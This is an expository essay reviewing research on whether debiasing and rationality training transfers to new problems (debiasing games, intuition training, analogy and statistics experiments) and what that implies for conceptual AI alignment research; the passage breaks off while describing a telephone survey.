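# Does Rationality and Debiasing Training Transfer? The Outcome Studies and What They Mean for Conceptual Alignment Research

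## What transfer of reasoning means and how a study can detect it

Transfer of reasoning means applying a way of thinking learned on one kind of problem to a different kind. Around 1900, many teachers believed in formal discipline, the doctrine that practice at a demanding subject such as Latin strengthens the mind in general. Edward Thorndike and his colleagues were among the first psychologists to test this assumption, as *Rethinking Transfer* recounts, and the debate they started continues. Today, designers of critical-thinking courses, computer games about cognitive bias, and workshops in applied rationality (the practical teaching of thinking and planning techniques) claim to teach general reasoning.

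Whether reasoning training transfers is a practical question for the small field of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. If someone who hopes to work in the field spends a week learning general habits of good reasoning, such as looking for evidence against a favourite idea, will their later research be any better?

### The research that the training is supposed to improve

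*Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (adamShimi, 2021) divides alignment work into two kinds. Applied alignment research, which makes up a good deal of the work, tests ideas by experiment and adapts fields such as deep learning to alignment questions. Conceptual alignment research works out what the problems are, such as what it would mean for an AI system to deceive or to seek power, and looks for approaches to them, mainly by argument.

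In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes conceptual research from what he calls normal science by how people can check the work. In normal science they can check a claim against data or a proof, but in conceptual research they have to rely mainly on "just thinking about it". His standard examples of conceptual research are philosophy and futurism, where he thinks humanity's record of reaching agreement is much weaker. The distinction is blurry. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay objected that conceptual work is also important in normal science, and described looking up how long the body takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters and finding very different numbers. Somebody has to think about why those measurements disagree, but they at least have measurements to think about, which is not true for many questions in alignment.

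Much of conceptual research aims at what the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long worked on alignment theory, calls deconfusion. *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (Soares, 2018) defines this as making it possible to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Soares's example is infinity. If 8 plus infinity is still infinity, then subtracting infinity from both sides seems to give 8 = 0. Good mathematicians in 1700 had no coherent reply. Georg Cantor later supplied one by defining two collections as the same size if their members can be paired off one to one. If you add eight items to the front of an endless list, you can still pair the new list with the old one by matching first with first, second with second, and so on forever. The two lists are therefore the same size, and "subtract infinity" has no definite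 meaning. Resolving the confusion took a better concept rather than a new fact about the world, and once Cantor had that concept, a student could learn it in an afternoon.

Some alignment questions are still at the 1700 stage, where people can see that a question matters but can't yet state it precisely. Soares gives the example of the difference between a program that reasons about a Go board and a system that reasons about the real world. The difference plainly matters for safety, but he could not say precisely what it is.

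He also conceded that outsiders must judge progress of this kind mostly through abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. This makes it harder to correct for confirmation bias, the habit of seeking, reading and weighing evidence in ways that favour the hypothesis one already holds. A biased experimentalist will eventually run an experiment that refutes a favoured theory, but a biased conceptual researcher might hold on to a mistaken one for years. Good reasoning habits therefore plausibly matter more in conceptual research than in most work, but the lack of an experimental check also makes it hard to tell whether anyone has acquired them.

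### Near and far transfer

Near transfer is transfer to problems that closely resemble the training, and far transfer is transfer to problems that differ from it in subject, form, setting or time. The National Research Council's *Learning and Transfer* (2000) summarises an older account, in which near transfer is from one school task to a highly similar one and far transfer is from school subjects to life outside school. In this account, the more elements two tasks share, the more transfer there should be between them.

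On any of these definitions, transfer can be "far" in several ways. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and Where Do We Apply What We Learn?*, identified nine dimensions. Three concern what a person carries over: how specific the learned skill is, what change in performance the researcher looks for (speed, accuracy or choice of approach), and how much the person has to remember unaided. The other six concern the context: subject, physical setting, time, purpose, social setting and the form of the test. A task can be near to the training on one dimension and far from it on another. The education writer David Didau gives the example of students who easily use what they learned in history lessons in the examination hall, but cannot apply their skill at analysing historical sources to a literary text.

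Suppose an instructor writes down the numbers 2, 4, 6 and explains that they obey a hidden rule. Students try to find the rule by proposing other triples, and the instructor answers yes or no to each. Many people guess "even numbers going up by two", propose 8, 10, 12, hear a yes, and feel surer. The rule is actually "any rising numbers". Students who only propose triples that fit their guess will never find out that it is too narrow, but if they propose 1, 2, 3, which doesn't fit, the instructor's yes shows them the mistake. The lesson teaches students to look for evidence that could prove them wrong. A researcher could look for its effect in three places, each further from the lesson itself.

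| Dimension | Similar puzzle, same day | Business case, weeks later | Research argument, a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Hidden rules again | A product launch | AI alignment |
| Physical setting | Same classroom | Another classroom | The person's own desk |
| Time | Under an hour | Several weeks | A year |
| Purpose | Exercise | Coursework | The person's actual job |
| Social setting | Alone, instructor present | A class of fellow students | Colleagues who mostly share the view |
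| Form of test | Short answers, right or wrong | A decision with written reasons | A long essay with no agreed answer |

The memory demands also change. With the second puzzle, the lesson is fresh and obviously relevant, so the student only has to apply it. A year later, the researcher has a seemingly good argument that some training method will produce an honest AI system, and nothing about it resembles a row of numbers. The researcher has to notice, unprompted, that the old lesson applies, then recall it, and then work out what would count as a disconfirming case, and the habit can fail at any of these steps.

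The literature on transfer can look contradictory because there are so many kinds of distance. *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* reports that some scholars find hardly any transfer, others find it everywhere once they know where to look, and still others doubt that the concept is workable. Dinsmore and colleagues (2014) cite a review of transfer studies published from 2003 to 2009, many of which never defined the term. Barnett and Ceci argue that scholars on different sides were comparing "apples and oranges" and that the search for a single effect size for far transfer is misguided. They conclude that a century of research gives substantial evidence of transfer under some conditions, but that the critical conditions for many important questions remain untested.

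Despite that diagnosis, some claims of transfer can be tested and may fail. The claim that chess lessons raise general intelligence, for example, specifies a skill and a context, so a study can test it. *No "Far Transfer"* (Fradera, 2017) reports that Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet did this for chess, music and memory training and judged the evidence for far transfer very weak. But the diagnosis does mean that we can't infer the right-hand column of the table from a success in the left-hand column.

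### Reading an effect size

Studies of training usually report their results as an effect size, written d or g. It is a difference between two means, expressed in standard deviations:

d = (mean A − mean B) / standard deviation

The g version adds a small correction for small samples. If untrained people average 50 on a reasoning test, with a standard deviation of 10, and trained people average 53, then d is 0.3. If scores follow a bell curve, this modest gain takes a person from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd, and a randomly chosen trained person will score higher than a randomly chosen untrained person about 58% of the time.

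The size of d depends on which two means are subtracted. A between-group d compares trained people with untrained people at the same time, while a pre-post d compares the same people before and after training. Suppose a trained group's average rises from 50 to 56 over a year, a similar untrained group's rises from 50 to 54, and the standard deviation is 10. The pre-post d for training is 0.6, but the between-group d is only 0.2 because the untrained group also gained 4 points. Both numbers are correct, but a reader who sees "d = 0.6" in one paper and "d = 0.2" in another could easily and wrongly conclude that the first course was three times as good.

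There is a second trap in the denominator. Some authors divide a pre-post gain by the ordinary spread of scores, others by the standard deviation of the individual changes. If the spread is the same at both tests and r is the correlation between them, then

standard deviation of change = standard deviation × √(2(1 − r))

When people mostly keep their rank order, r is high and they change by similar amounts, so dividing the gain by the spread of the changes gives a bigger number. At r = 0.8, a gain of 0.3 ordinary standard deviations becomes 0.47.

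Real studies differ in this way. Dan Keys's *2015 Longitudinal Study* surveyed people who had attended workshops of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). It divides by the ordinary spread and reports a rise in emotional stability of d = 0.13. Its test statistic implies that dividing by the spread of the changes would have given about 0.24. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) tested debiasing training, which is instruction or practice meant to make a person commit a known reasoning error less often. It uses the spread of the changes for one of its main results, a d of 0.78. Either method is acceptable, but 0.13 and 0.78 can't be compared directly because they were calculated differently.

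### What a study needs before it can claim transfer

If trainees score higher a year after the week-long course than they did before it, several things besides the course could have raised their scores.

Practice effects are gains that come from having taken the same or a similar test before. Regression to the mean is the tendency of people first measured at an unusually high or low point to be closer to their own average the next time. In Keys's example, episodes of depression tend to last some months, so patients who start out depressed will improve on average whatever the treatment does. Attrition is the loss of participants between the first test and the last, and it makes a course look more effective than it is if the people who gained least drop out. Keys notes that some drug programmes report superb success rates among those who finish because nearly everyone who relapses drops out.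 Socially desirable answering is giving the response that looks good instead of the true one. People in their twenties also learn things over a year whether or not they attend a workshop.

The standard remedy is an untrained control group of comparable people who take the same tests. Comparable people are hard to find because those who sign up for a reasoning course differ from those who don't, so the best design randomly chooses which applicants attend. Practice, regression and ordinary growth then affect both groups about equally, and subtracting one group's result from the other's removes those effects. This design is hard to carry out. Keys explains that CFAR left a control group out of its survey because it would have had to find people who wanted to come and then keep them away for a year.

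A control group has limits too. If disappointed trainees stop answering emails, attrition will distort the comparison despite random assignment, because the untrained group has no such reason to drop out. A control group also doesn't help much with socially desirable answering because, as Keys explains, a course changes people's opinion of which answer is desirable. Someone who has just spent four days hearing that they should plan for obstacles may rate themselves higher on "I plan for obstacles" without planning any differently. Researchers can address this by watching what people do on a task or by asking their friends. And if the control group simply stays at home, a difference between the groups may show only that a week among bright and enthusiastic people is good for motivation. Giving the control group a week on another subject would separate that effect from the effect of the training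 itself.

The test also has to differ from the lesson. A student who does well on another hidden-rule puzzle may have learned to look for disconfirming evidence, or only to try something odd in puzzles of that kind. A study can distinguish the two only by using a different kind of problem. Tests of whether students remember the lesson are weaker still. *Rethinking Transfer* collects studies in which a transfer test was more sensitive than a memory test to differences between ways of learning.

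The study also needs a delay between training and testing to measure retention, which is how much of a training effect remains after some time. Retention differs from transfer, since a person can stay good at puzzles for years and never use the trick on anything else. A claim about later research needs evidence of both. The National Academies make the related point that people in workplace training may learn a task quite well by the course's standards and later find that what they learned is not enough for the job.

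Studies most rarely meet the requirement that trainees not know they are being tested. *Transfer*, a review written for biology teachers, reports that students have often learned the relevant material but do not realise that it applies in the new context. A questionnaire from the course's organisers headed "reasoning survey" removes that difficulty, so it measures whether people can use the habit when reminded of it. Researchers get no such reminder in their work, so a more informative measure is an unannounced test, such as a decision that trainees make for a grade or for money without connecting it to the course.

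A study that meets all of these conditions must also be large. It needs about 175 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a between-group d of 0.3 at the usual threshold of statistical significance. With 20 in each group, it will probably find no significant difference even if the course works moderately well, so null results from small studies are poor evidence that training fails.

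Studies of conceptual research need larger samples because their outcomes are harder to measure. An essay on what it means to reason about the real world has no answer key, so people have to grade it without knowing whether the writer took the course, and competent graders will disagree. If only half of the variation in grades reflects real differences in quality and the rest is noise, a true effect of 0.3 shrinks to a measured 0.21, and the study needs about 350 people in each group to detect it.

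## Short debiasing lessons tested in the laboratory

Laboratory puzzles, unlike essays on alignment, usually have answer keys. Psychologists who wanted to train people out of their biases therefore began with quizzes and estimates they could score, but the early results were disappointing.

### Fischhoff's four strategies

Baruch Fischhoff's 1982 chapter *Debiasing* compares attempts to remove a bias with destructive testing in engineering. Engineers push a design past its limits to find out where they can trust it. Psychologists can test a bias in the same way by trying to eliminate it, and if they succeed, they have also improved someone's judgment.

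Fischhoff proposed four strategies, each requiring more of the trainer than the last. For overconfidence, the first is to warn people that they misjudge how sure they ought to be. The second is to add that they are usually too sure. The third is to give feedback, such as showing a trainee that only 70% of the answers she called certain were right. The fourth is to train her at length, with coaching and more feedback, until she does better.

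In eight experiments on people's confidence in their own judgments, Fischhoff and Slovic (1978), in *A Little Learning*, found that nearly everyone was overconfident, even after a warning that the tasks were hard. Feedback worked better. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, tried to improve people's calibration with 11 sessions of 200 probability judgments each, giving detailed feedback after every session. If you are well calibrated, about 70% of the statements you call 70% likely turn out to be true. People learned a good deal, almost all of it from the first round of feedback, and a second experiment with only three sessions showed the same pattern. The improvement carried over modestly to several related probability tasks and not at all to two others, so the training did little to build a general skill.

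*Game-based Training to Mitigate Three Forms of Cognitive Bias* (Clegg, Martey and colleagues, 2014) cites earlier work in which training made a bias worse. Long professional training did not guarantee good general judgment either. Morewedge and colleagues mention weather forecasters who judge the chance of rain very well but are overconfident about general knowledge. They also cite a finding that philosophers trained in logic reverse their preferences between similar moral dilemmas just as other academics do, which suggests that practice in careful argument is not enough to protect against bias.

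One reason for the failures is that correcting a bad intuition takes several steps, and a warning helps with the first at most. According to *A User's Guide to Debiasing* (Soll, Milkman and Payne, 2015), a person has to pay attention, understand the right rule at least roughly, and then apply it reasonably well.

Scientists and policymakers turned to changing the task instead of training the person. For example, if employees underestimate how fast savings grow, an employer can show them a graph rather than teach them about compound interest. This often works, but the employees won't have a graph when they face a different problem. Someone working alone on an abstract argument can't rely on anybody else to lay it out helpfully, so whether training can reduce bias still matters for conceptual research.

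### A video against a detective game

In 2005 a US presidential commission reported that intelligence analysts who were convinced that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction had tended to discount evidence that it didn't. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, later paid for the development of games for debiasing training under a programme called Sirius.

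Morewedge and colleagues used this money to run two experiments, each on three biases that IARPA had picked as important for analysts. The first covered the bias blind spot (the belief that one is less biased than other people), confirmation bias, and the fundamental attribution error (explaining what people do by their character when their situation explains it better). The second covered anchoring (giving too much weight to the first piece of information), overreliance on representativeness (judging how likely something is by how well it fits a type), and social projection (assuming that others think and feel as one does).

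In each experiment, some people watched a 30-minute video and others played a computer game lasting about an hour. In the video, a narrator defines the biases, actors commit them in short scenes, and the narrator suggests remedies such as considering alternative explanations. This amounts to Fischhoff's first two strategies plus some advice, while the game uses all four strategies.

The first game is *Missing: The Pursuit of Terry Hughes*. The player searches for a missing neighbour whose disappearance is linked to fraud by her employer, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Debiasing Your Decisions*. The game has three levels, each a cycle of play and review.

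In each level, the player has to make decisions on limited evidence, such as how to test a hypothesis or interpret a character's behaviour. A player who suspects the neighbour, for instance, might look only for signs of guilt. When the level ends, experts explain each bias with examples. The player then estimates how biased their own choices were, which tests for the bias blind spot, and gets personal feedback on how biased those choices really were. Finally, the player does practice problems on confirmation bias, with feedback on each one, before going on to the next level.

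The researchers recruited 278 people in Pittsburgh for the first experiment and 269 for the second. After exclusions for crashes, failed attention checks and similar problems, 243 and 238 completed the laboratory session, about two thirds of them in the game groups. Everyone took a test of the three biases before training and another immediately after. A third test followed online, eight weeks later in the first experiment and twelve weeks later in the second. About a fifth of the participants did not take the third test, with nearly equal dropout rates in the game and video groups.

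Each test used new questions, and scores ran from 0 (no biased answers) to 100 (all answers biased). The table gives the reduction in bias since the pretest as a pre-post d.

| Bias | Game, same day | Game, follow-up | Video, same day | Video, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1 (follow-up at 8 weeks)** | | | | |
| All three biases | 1.68 | 1.11 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Bias blind spot | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
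| Fundamental attribution error | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Confirmation bias | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| **Experiment 2 (follow-up at 12 weeks)** | | | | |
| All three biases | 1.74 | 1.16 | 1.75 | 1.07 |
| Anchoring | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Representativeness | 1.51 | 1.05 | 1.80 | 1.09 |
| Social projection | 1.11 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.14 |

These reductions are very large by the standards of educational research, and most of the improvement remained two or three months later. The game's effect on confirmation bias, probably the most important of the six biases for conceptual research, was less durable and fell by nearly half in eight weeks.

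In the second experiment, the game and the video had nearly the same overall d on the day of the training, but bias fell by 32% among players and 26% among viewers, a statistically significant difference. The d values don't show this difference because the spread of scores differed between the groups.

The most interesting result for transfer concerns six forms of confirmation bias, of which the first game taught three. The taught forms were choosing questions to test a guess about someone's personality, working out which of several factors caused an outcome, and one of two puzzles by the psychologist Peter Wason. One Wason puzzle is to find the hidden rule behind 2, 4, 6, and the other is to decide which cards you must turn over to check a rule. The untaught forms were the other Wason puzzle, judging whether two things go together, and choosing between a vividly and a blandly described person.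 In this last task, people tend to pick the vivid person whether asked who is more confident or who is more insecure, because a rich description contains evidence for either.

Right after the game, d was 0.78 for the taught forms and 0.79 for the untaught ones. Eight weeks later it was 0.24 for the taught forms and 0.65 for the untaught.

If we take these figures at face value, players acquired a lasting general habit of looking for disconfirming evidence. But the untaught forms held up better than the taught ones, which is odd because I would expect a lesson to fade at least as fast on problems it never covered. The gap may be noise, since Morewedge and colleagues found no significant difference between the two sets at follow-up once they adjusted for pretest scores. Even if the gains are real, they show transfer only from one kind of short test question about confirmation bias to another.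 Sellier and colleagues (2019) later tested the same game's effect on a business case.

### Both groups were trained

Neither experiment had an untrained control group, so the figures in the table may include practice effects. By the third test, participants had seen two sets of similar questions and knew what the researchers were looking for.

The bias blind spot shows how this could matter. On the test, people rate how biased they are compared with their peers, and answering "less biased" counts as bias. Someone who has just learned that people tend to give this answer can avoid it, which lowers their score even if they are no more suspicious of their own reasoning. The test for the attribution error has a similar problem. Explaining behavior by a person's character is scored as biased, so a player who had learned to blame the situation every time would appear to be free of the bias.

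The comparison between the game and the video is still informative because the researchers assigned people to the two at random. Their test statistics, which adjust for pretest scores, imply that the game had an overall advantage of roughly d = 0.5 at eight weeks in the first experiment and 0.3 at twelve weeks in the second, where it narrowly missed statistical significance. For confirmation bias, the advantage at eight weeks was also about 0.3. These estimates are slightly too high, because adjusting for pretest scores shrinks the standard deviation used to calculate d. But if the video also helped, the game's full effect is larger than its advantage over the video. The game's true effect is therefore probably somewhere between a d of 0.3 to 0.5 and the 1.1 in the table.

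It is also unclear whether the game did better because it gave players personal feedback and practice, which is the obvious explanation, or because it took twice as long. In the first experiment, half the players played only the first of the three levels, and their overall bias reduction did not differ significantly from that of the people who played all three. This is some evidence against the extra time being the reason, but it also means nobody has shown that the second and third rounds of practice help.

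### Recognising a bias and avoiding it

Morewedge and colleagues also tested whether participants could recognise and name a bias from a description of someone committing it. On the day of the training, viewers of the video scored higher on this test than players of the game. In the first experiment, viewers' scores rose from 35 to 69 points out of 100, and players' scores rose from 36 to 59. In the second, viewers reached 74 and players 63. In both experiments, though, the players were better at avoiding biases.

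Morewedge and colleagues don't explain the split, but it makes sense given what each group did. Viewers spent half an hour watching other people make mistakes and hearing them named, while players spent much of their time making the mistakes themselves. Spotting a bias in an actor is a different skill from spotting it in yourself, and people are much better at the first, a tendency known as the bias blind spot.

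The viewers' advantage in knowledge didn't last either. By the follow-up, both groups scored around 50 in both experiments. That was still well above where they had started, but the viewers had lost more than half of their gains.

The experiments give us no reason to expect that the people who can name the most biases will be the least biased, so a test of knowledge alone is not enough to judge a course in reasoning. A reading group on cognitive biases could pass such a test because its members can name thirty of them, whether or not they had become less biased.

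### Other games from the same programme

Other teams in the Sirius programme also built games and compared them with training videos. Clegg and colleagues worked on CYCLES, a puzzle game about the same three biases as *Missing: The Pursuit of Terry Hughes*. Players pass through nine rooms and collect a tool for each bias. Scales remind them to balance confirming and disconfirming evidence, goggles help them look for situational explanations, and a sign warns them that they are always blind to their own biases.

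The researchers randomly assigned 335 students to play the game once, play it twice with a gap of 7 to 10 days, or watch a 30-minute video. Players showed less bias than viewers, both immediately and eight weeks later. The second session made no difference to scores that day but significantly improved retention. If that holds for other lessons, testing students only on the last afternoon of a course will not detect the benefit of repetition.

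The test closely resembled the lesson, though. In one question, participants imagine a free flight to a country whose language they don't speak, decide whether to go, and then rate the importance of six further questions, three of which could support the decision and three of which could undermine it. The bias score is the difference between the two sets of ratings. A player who remembers the scales can give all six the same rating and get a perfect score of zero without thinking about the trip. Clegg and colleagues had a partial answer to this worry. An independent group used the game with its own tests, which the developers had never seen, and confirmed the main findings.

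A larger experiment with CYCLES gave weaker results. In *Testing the Power of Game Lessons*, Martey, Shaw and colleagues (2017) had 480 students play one of four versions of the game or watch the video. The versions differed in artwork and amount of story, neither of which affected overall learning. The game outperformed the video on two of the three biases immediately, but on only one after eight weeks. Only 184 of the students took the eight-week test, so that comparison is less reliable.

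The third game, MACBETH, casts players as intelligence analysts who gather and assess data to prevent terrorist attacks. *Implicit and explicit training in the mitigation of cognitive bias* reports an experiment with 703 people in which the game, when its training was explicit, reduced the attribution error and confirmation bias more than a video did. Making biased decisions in a game may therefore not be enough unless the training also explains the bias. In *Mitigation of Cognitive Bias with a Serious Game*, Dunbar and colleagues (2017) varied the timing and source of the feedback in two further studies and again found the game more effective overall than a professional training video.

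Across these experiments, games usually reduced bias more than videos did, though not for every bias, and the advantage did not always last. Whether games work better than no training, and by how much, is a separate question. Clegg and colleagues call the video a control condition, but Martey and colleagues say they did not intend it as a traditional control.

Not every game produces the long retention seen in the Pittsburgh experiments. *Training Anchoring and Representativeness Bias Mitigation Through a Digital Game* (2016) compared a game, a slideshow and a combination of the two. The game and the slideshow each reduced bias at first, but the effects had weakened four weeks later. People who saw the slideshow and then played the game did best at both times. This fits the distinction between knowing about a bias and avoiding it, since the slideshow supplied the knowledge and the game supplied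 the practice.

### Training the first answer that comes to mind

The psychologist Wim De Neys and his colleagues in Paris have tested much shorter lessons against an untrained control group. In one of their problems, a banana and an apple cost $1.40 together, and the banana costs $1 more than the apple. How much does the apple cost? Most people want to say 40 cents, but then the banana would cost $1.40 and the two together $1.80. The right answer is 20 cents.

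The lesson consists of little more than that paragraph. In *Adieu Bias*, Franiatte, Boissin and colleagues (2024) tested it on French speakers with three types of problem. Besides the fruit puzzle, they used base-rate problems, in which a stereotype conflicts with the fact that, say, 996 of 1,000 people in a sample are writers. They also used conjunction problems, in which people rate "a longshoreman and a stargazer" as more probable than "a longshoreman", although the pair can't be more probable than either part. For each type, participants solved some problems, worked through three more, and then solved another set. The 70 people in the training group read an explanation after each of the middle three, while the 77 in the control group solved the same three without explanations.

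Franiatte and colleagues also wanted to know whether training improves people's intuitions or only helps them correct bad ones. They asked participants for two answers to every problem. Participants had to give the first within a time limit of 3 to 8 seconds, depending on the type of problem, while holding a pattern of dots in memory, which leaves little capacity for careful thought. The second answer had no time limit.

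| Correct answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Quick answer, trained | 38% | 83% |
| Quick answer, untrained | 33% | 39% |
| Considered answer, trained | 52% | 84% |
| Considered answer, untrained | 43% | 44% |

After training, most people gave the right answer immediately. About half of the training group improved, nearly a third had already been right before training, and 16% stayed biased.

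Franiatte and colleagues also checked for overcorrection, where people who have learned to distrust obvious answers start rejecting correct ones. They included problems where the first intuition is right, and trained people still answered about 90% of these correctly. This check is a better safeguard than anything in the scoring of the Pittsburgh experiments. Conceptual researchers would need it too, because someone who has learned to distrust every idea they find attractive will also reject good ones.

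The untrained group saw dozens of these problems and barely improved, so practice alone seems to do little for such puzzles. That makes it more plausible that the training caused most of the improvement on the puzzle-like questions in the Pittsburgh experiments. It isn't evidence about the self-ratings, which participants could improve just by knowing the desired answer.

The experiment was not designed to test whether the improved intuition carries over to types of problem that nobody has explained, since trained participants got an explanation for all three types and took the test minutes later. But its design does allow a rough check. Participants did the three types one after another in random order, so about two thirds of the "before" scores come from people who had already finished at least one other type. If an explanation of one type made people better at the others, the training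 group should have been well ahead of the control group even on its "before" scores. It was ahead by 5 percentage points on quick answers and 9 on considered ones. That might reflect some carry-over, or the training group might simply have been slightly better at the outset. The lead is small compared with the 45-point rise in quick answers that followed an explanation of the type itself.

### Three techniques against confirmation bias

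In a 2023 registered report, which a journal accepts before anyone knows the results, psychologists tested three techniques for reducing confirmation bias and included a control group. They were interested in conflict and ideological extremism, so their study is closer to arguments that people care about than a puzzle with fruit is.

One technique was psychoeducation, or teaching people about the bias, which corresponds roughly to the first half of Fischhoff's list. Another was consider-the-opposite, where people ask themselves how the opposite of their view could be true. The third appealed to social norms, meaning what other people do or approve of.

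The control group showed confirmation bias in two ways. Its members preferred to read material that agreed with them (selective exposure), and they judged evidence more favourably when it supported their side (biased assimilation). The appeal to norms reduced selective exposure, but the researchers found little evidence that psychoeducation or consider-the-opposite did. None of the three significantly reduced biased assimilation.

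Consider-the-opposite made no clear difference here to what people read or how they weighed it, although both the videos and the games in Pittsburgh gave similar advice. One possible reason is that these participants got no personal feedback or repeated practice. Another is that giving balanced answers on a test of bias is easier than being fair to evidence against your own side.

The second possibility is more worrying for conceptual research, because a researcher who reads a strong objection to their own theory has already overcome selective exposure but may still weigh the objection unfairly. The one technique that helped worked through other people's expectations. So a research group that expects its members to read their critics might get them to read more criticism, but this experiment offers no evidence that they would judge it more fairly.

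## Experiments that test a taught rule on new problems

Players of the detective game improved on forms of confirmation bias the game had not covered, but the lesson and the test both consisted of short questions about the same bias. Other psychologists have taught people a principle in one setting and then given them a problem from a very different one, without telling them that the principle would solve it.

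### The general and the tumour

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave students a puzzle devised by Karl Duncker. A patient has a stomach tumour that surgeons can't remove. A strong enough ray will destroy the tumour, but it will also destroy the healthy tissue in its path. A weaker ray harms neither. The students had to work out how the doctor could destroy the tumour and spare the tissue.

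The best answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Only 2 of Duncker's 42 participants thought of this, and the experimenter prompted both of them.

Some students first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it like the spokes of a wheel, but they all have mines that only a large force would set off. The general splits his army into small groups and sends each down a different road so that they all arrive at once.

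The story contains the solution to the medical problem. To use it, a student has to remember the story, notice that it is relevant, match the army to the rays and the fortress to the tumour, and then apply the general's plan to the patient. The experiments show which of these steps is hard.

| Experiment | Solved with no relevant story | Solved with the story, no hint | Solved when told to use the story |
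|---|---|---|---|
| Story at hand, students thinking aloud | 0% | not tested | 100% |
| Story at hand, written answers | 8% | not tested | 76% |
| Story memorised along with two others | not tested | 20% | 92% |
| Story memorised alone | 10% | 35–41% | about 76% in total |

In the third experiment, 27 students memorised three stories for what they believed was a test of recall. Then they all got the tumour problem. The researchers told 12 of them that one of the stories might contain a hint, without saying which story or how it would help, and 11 of the 12 found the solution. Of the 15 who weren't told this, 3 found it, and probably only one of those had noticed the likeness between the story and the problem. The two groups remembered the fortress story equally well. The students without a hint had the knowledge and could almost certainly have applied it, but it didn't occur to most of them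 to try.

The groups were small, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance, and later work is consistent with it. Pedone (2001), summarising the research on this problem, reports that about 10% of people solve it without a story and about 30% with one, and that roughly another 50% succeed after a hint.

Gick and Holyoak found that students were no more likely to notice the likeness between the fortress story and the tumour problem if they had spent ten minutes on the problem before reading the story.

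Reading more than one story can help people transfer the solution. According to Needham and Begg (1991), people rarely did so unprompted after a single story, even if the experimenter stated the principle or drew a diagram of it, but they did so reliably after two. Comparing several cases also helped in experiments by Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), provided that the comparisons were specific. But the benefit seems fragile. Needham and Begg also cite a study in which people read two stories and then failed to transfer the solution when a new experimenter handed them the problem in a different ink and typeface. If such small changes can matter minutes after the lesson, we shouldn't assume that people will think of a workshop exercise when they need it at work a year later.

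Noticing a similarity can also mislead people. In one version of the story, the general digs a tunnel under the mines. Of the ten students who read it, eight proposed operating on the patient or inserting a tube, which the problem rules out, compared with 43% of the other students. Even the good analogy, the fortress story, reduced the number of other solutions students thought of. Those who had the story and knew they should use it averaged 1.2 other solutions, compared with 2.1 for students without a story. Much argument about future AI systems relies on analogies, such as the one with evolution, so someone trained to look for analogies would also need practice in finding where they fail.

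### Teaching the law of large numbers

A single story about a general may be a poor way to teach a principle. In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) directly taught the law of large numbers, the principle that the larger a random sample is, the more closely it is likely to resemble the population it comes from.

In the first experiment, 347 adults and high school students took part. Some of them read four pages about sampling and watched an experimenter draw gumballs from an urn in which 70% were blue. If n is the number of gumballs in a sample, the typical error in the percentage of blue ones is

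√(0.7 × 0.3 / n)

which is 46 percentage points for one gumball, 23 for four and 9 for twenty-five. Others read three everyday problems with model answers. A third group got both kinds of training, a fourth got a one-sentence reminder of the law, and a fifth got nothing.

In one model problem, the artistic director of a ballet company hires a few young dancers each year whose auditions she found brilliant, and most of them turn out to be only somewhat better than the rest. She concludes that they fear success. The model answer treats each dancer as an urn containing some proportion of brilliant movements. An audition is a small sample from the urn, so a brilliant audition may just be a lucky draw.

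An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 1,000 dancers audition and each attempts three difficult leaps. Fifty are future stars who land each leap half the time, and the other 950 land each leap one time in five. About 6 stars will land all three leaps (50 × 0.5³), but so will about 8 of the others (950 × 0.2³). More than half of the perfect auditions therefore come from ordinary dancers, so the director will be disappointed even if fear plays no part.

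The test included a similar problem about a head nurse. Some of her new recruits seem exceptionally compassionate in their first few days but turn out to be much like the others. She thinks they build up a shell to protect themselves. A trainee who understood the ballet problem could see that a few days are also a small sample.

| Training | Answers that used a statistical idea | Share of those that used it well |
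|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 54% |
| One-sentence reminder | 44% | 58% |
| Rule and gumballs | 56% | 67% |
| Three worked examples | 54% | 66% |
| Rule, gumballs and examples | 64% | 71% |

Multiplying the two columns shows that good statistical answers rose from about 23% to 46% of all answers, a large gain for 25 minutes of training.

The gains also carried over to other kinds of problems. All three examples were about things that can be measured fairly objectively, such as the performance of lawyers or baseball players, but readers improved just as much on problems about lotteries and personal impressions. In a second experiment, with 166 students, three groups learned the rule with gumballs and then each read examples of only one kind of problem, while a control group got no training. In the trained groups, 72% to 81% of answers were statistical, compared with 53% in the control group.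 Trained students did no better on the kind of problem they had studied than on the other kinds.

The researchers also checked whether trainees had simply learned to complain about small samples, using seven problems where that complaint would be wrong. There was little sign of this mistake on four of the problems. On the other three, about 16% of trained people made it, compared with 10% of untrained people.

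But this result calls for caution, because the test came straight after the lesson and its instructions told trained people that the law might help with many of the problems. A hint of that kind accounted for nearly all the improvement on the tumour problem. The group that got only a reminder shows that a hint does very little without training, but the experiment doesn't show how much training helps on its own.

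A better score doesn't always mean a better conclusion, either. In another of the model problems, a student finds that 68% of 110 baseball players improved after they got married. An official objects that marriage brings responsibilities that will distract a player. The model answer dismisses the objection because the official has no data, and concludes from the large sample that marriage is good for players. But the student never checked whether unmarried players of the same age also improved, as they might simply from gaining experience. Someone could learn this lesson perfectly and still accept a bad argument, because the law of large numbers only helps with errors that come from small samples.

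### A telephone survey about sport

The last experiment by Fong and colleagues addressed both the hint and the timing. They randomly selected 193 men from the class list of a large introductory statistics course at the University of Michigan, half to be telephoned in the first week of the semester and half in the last. The test was unannounced. The caller said she was surveying students' opinions on sport, and none of the students voiced any suspicion.

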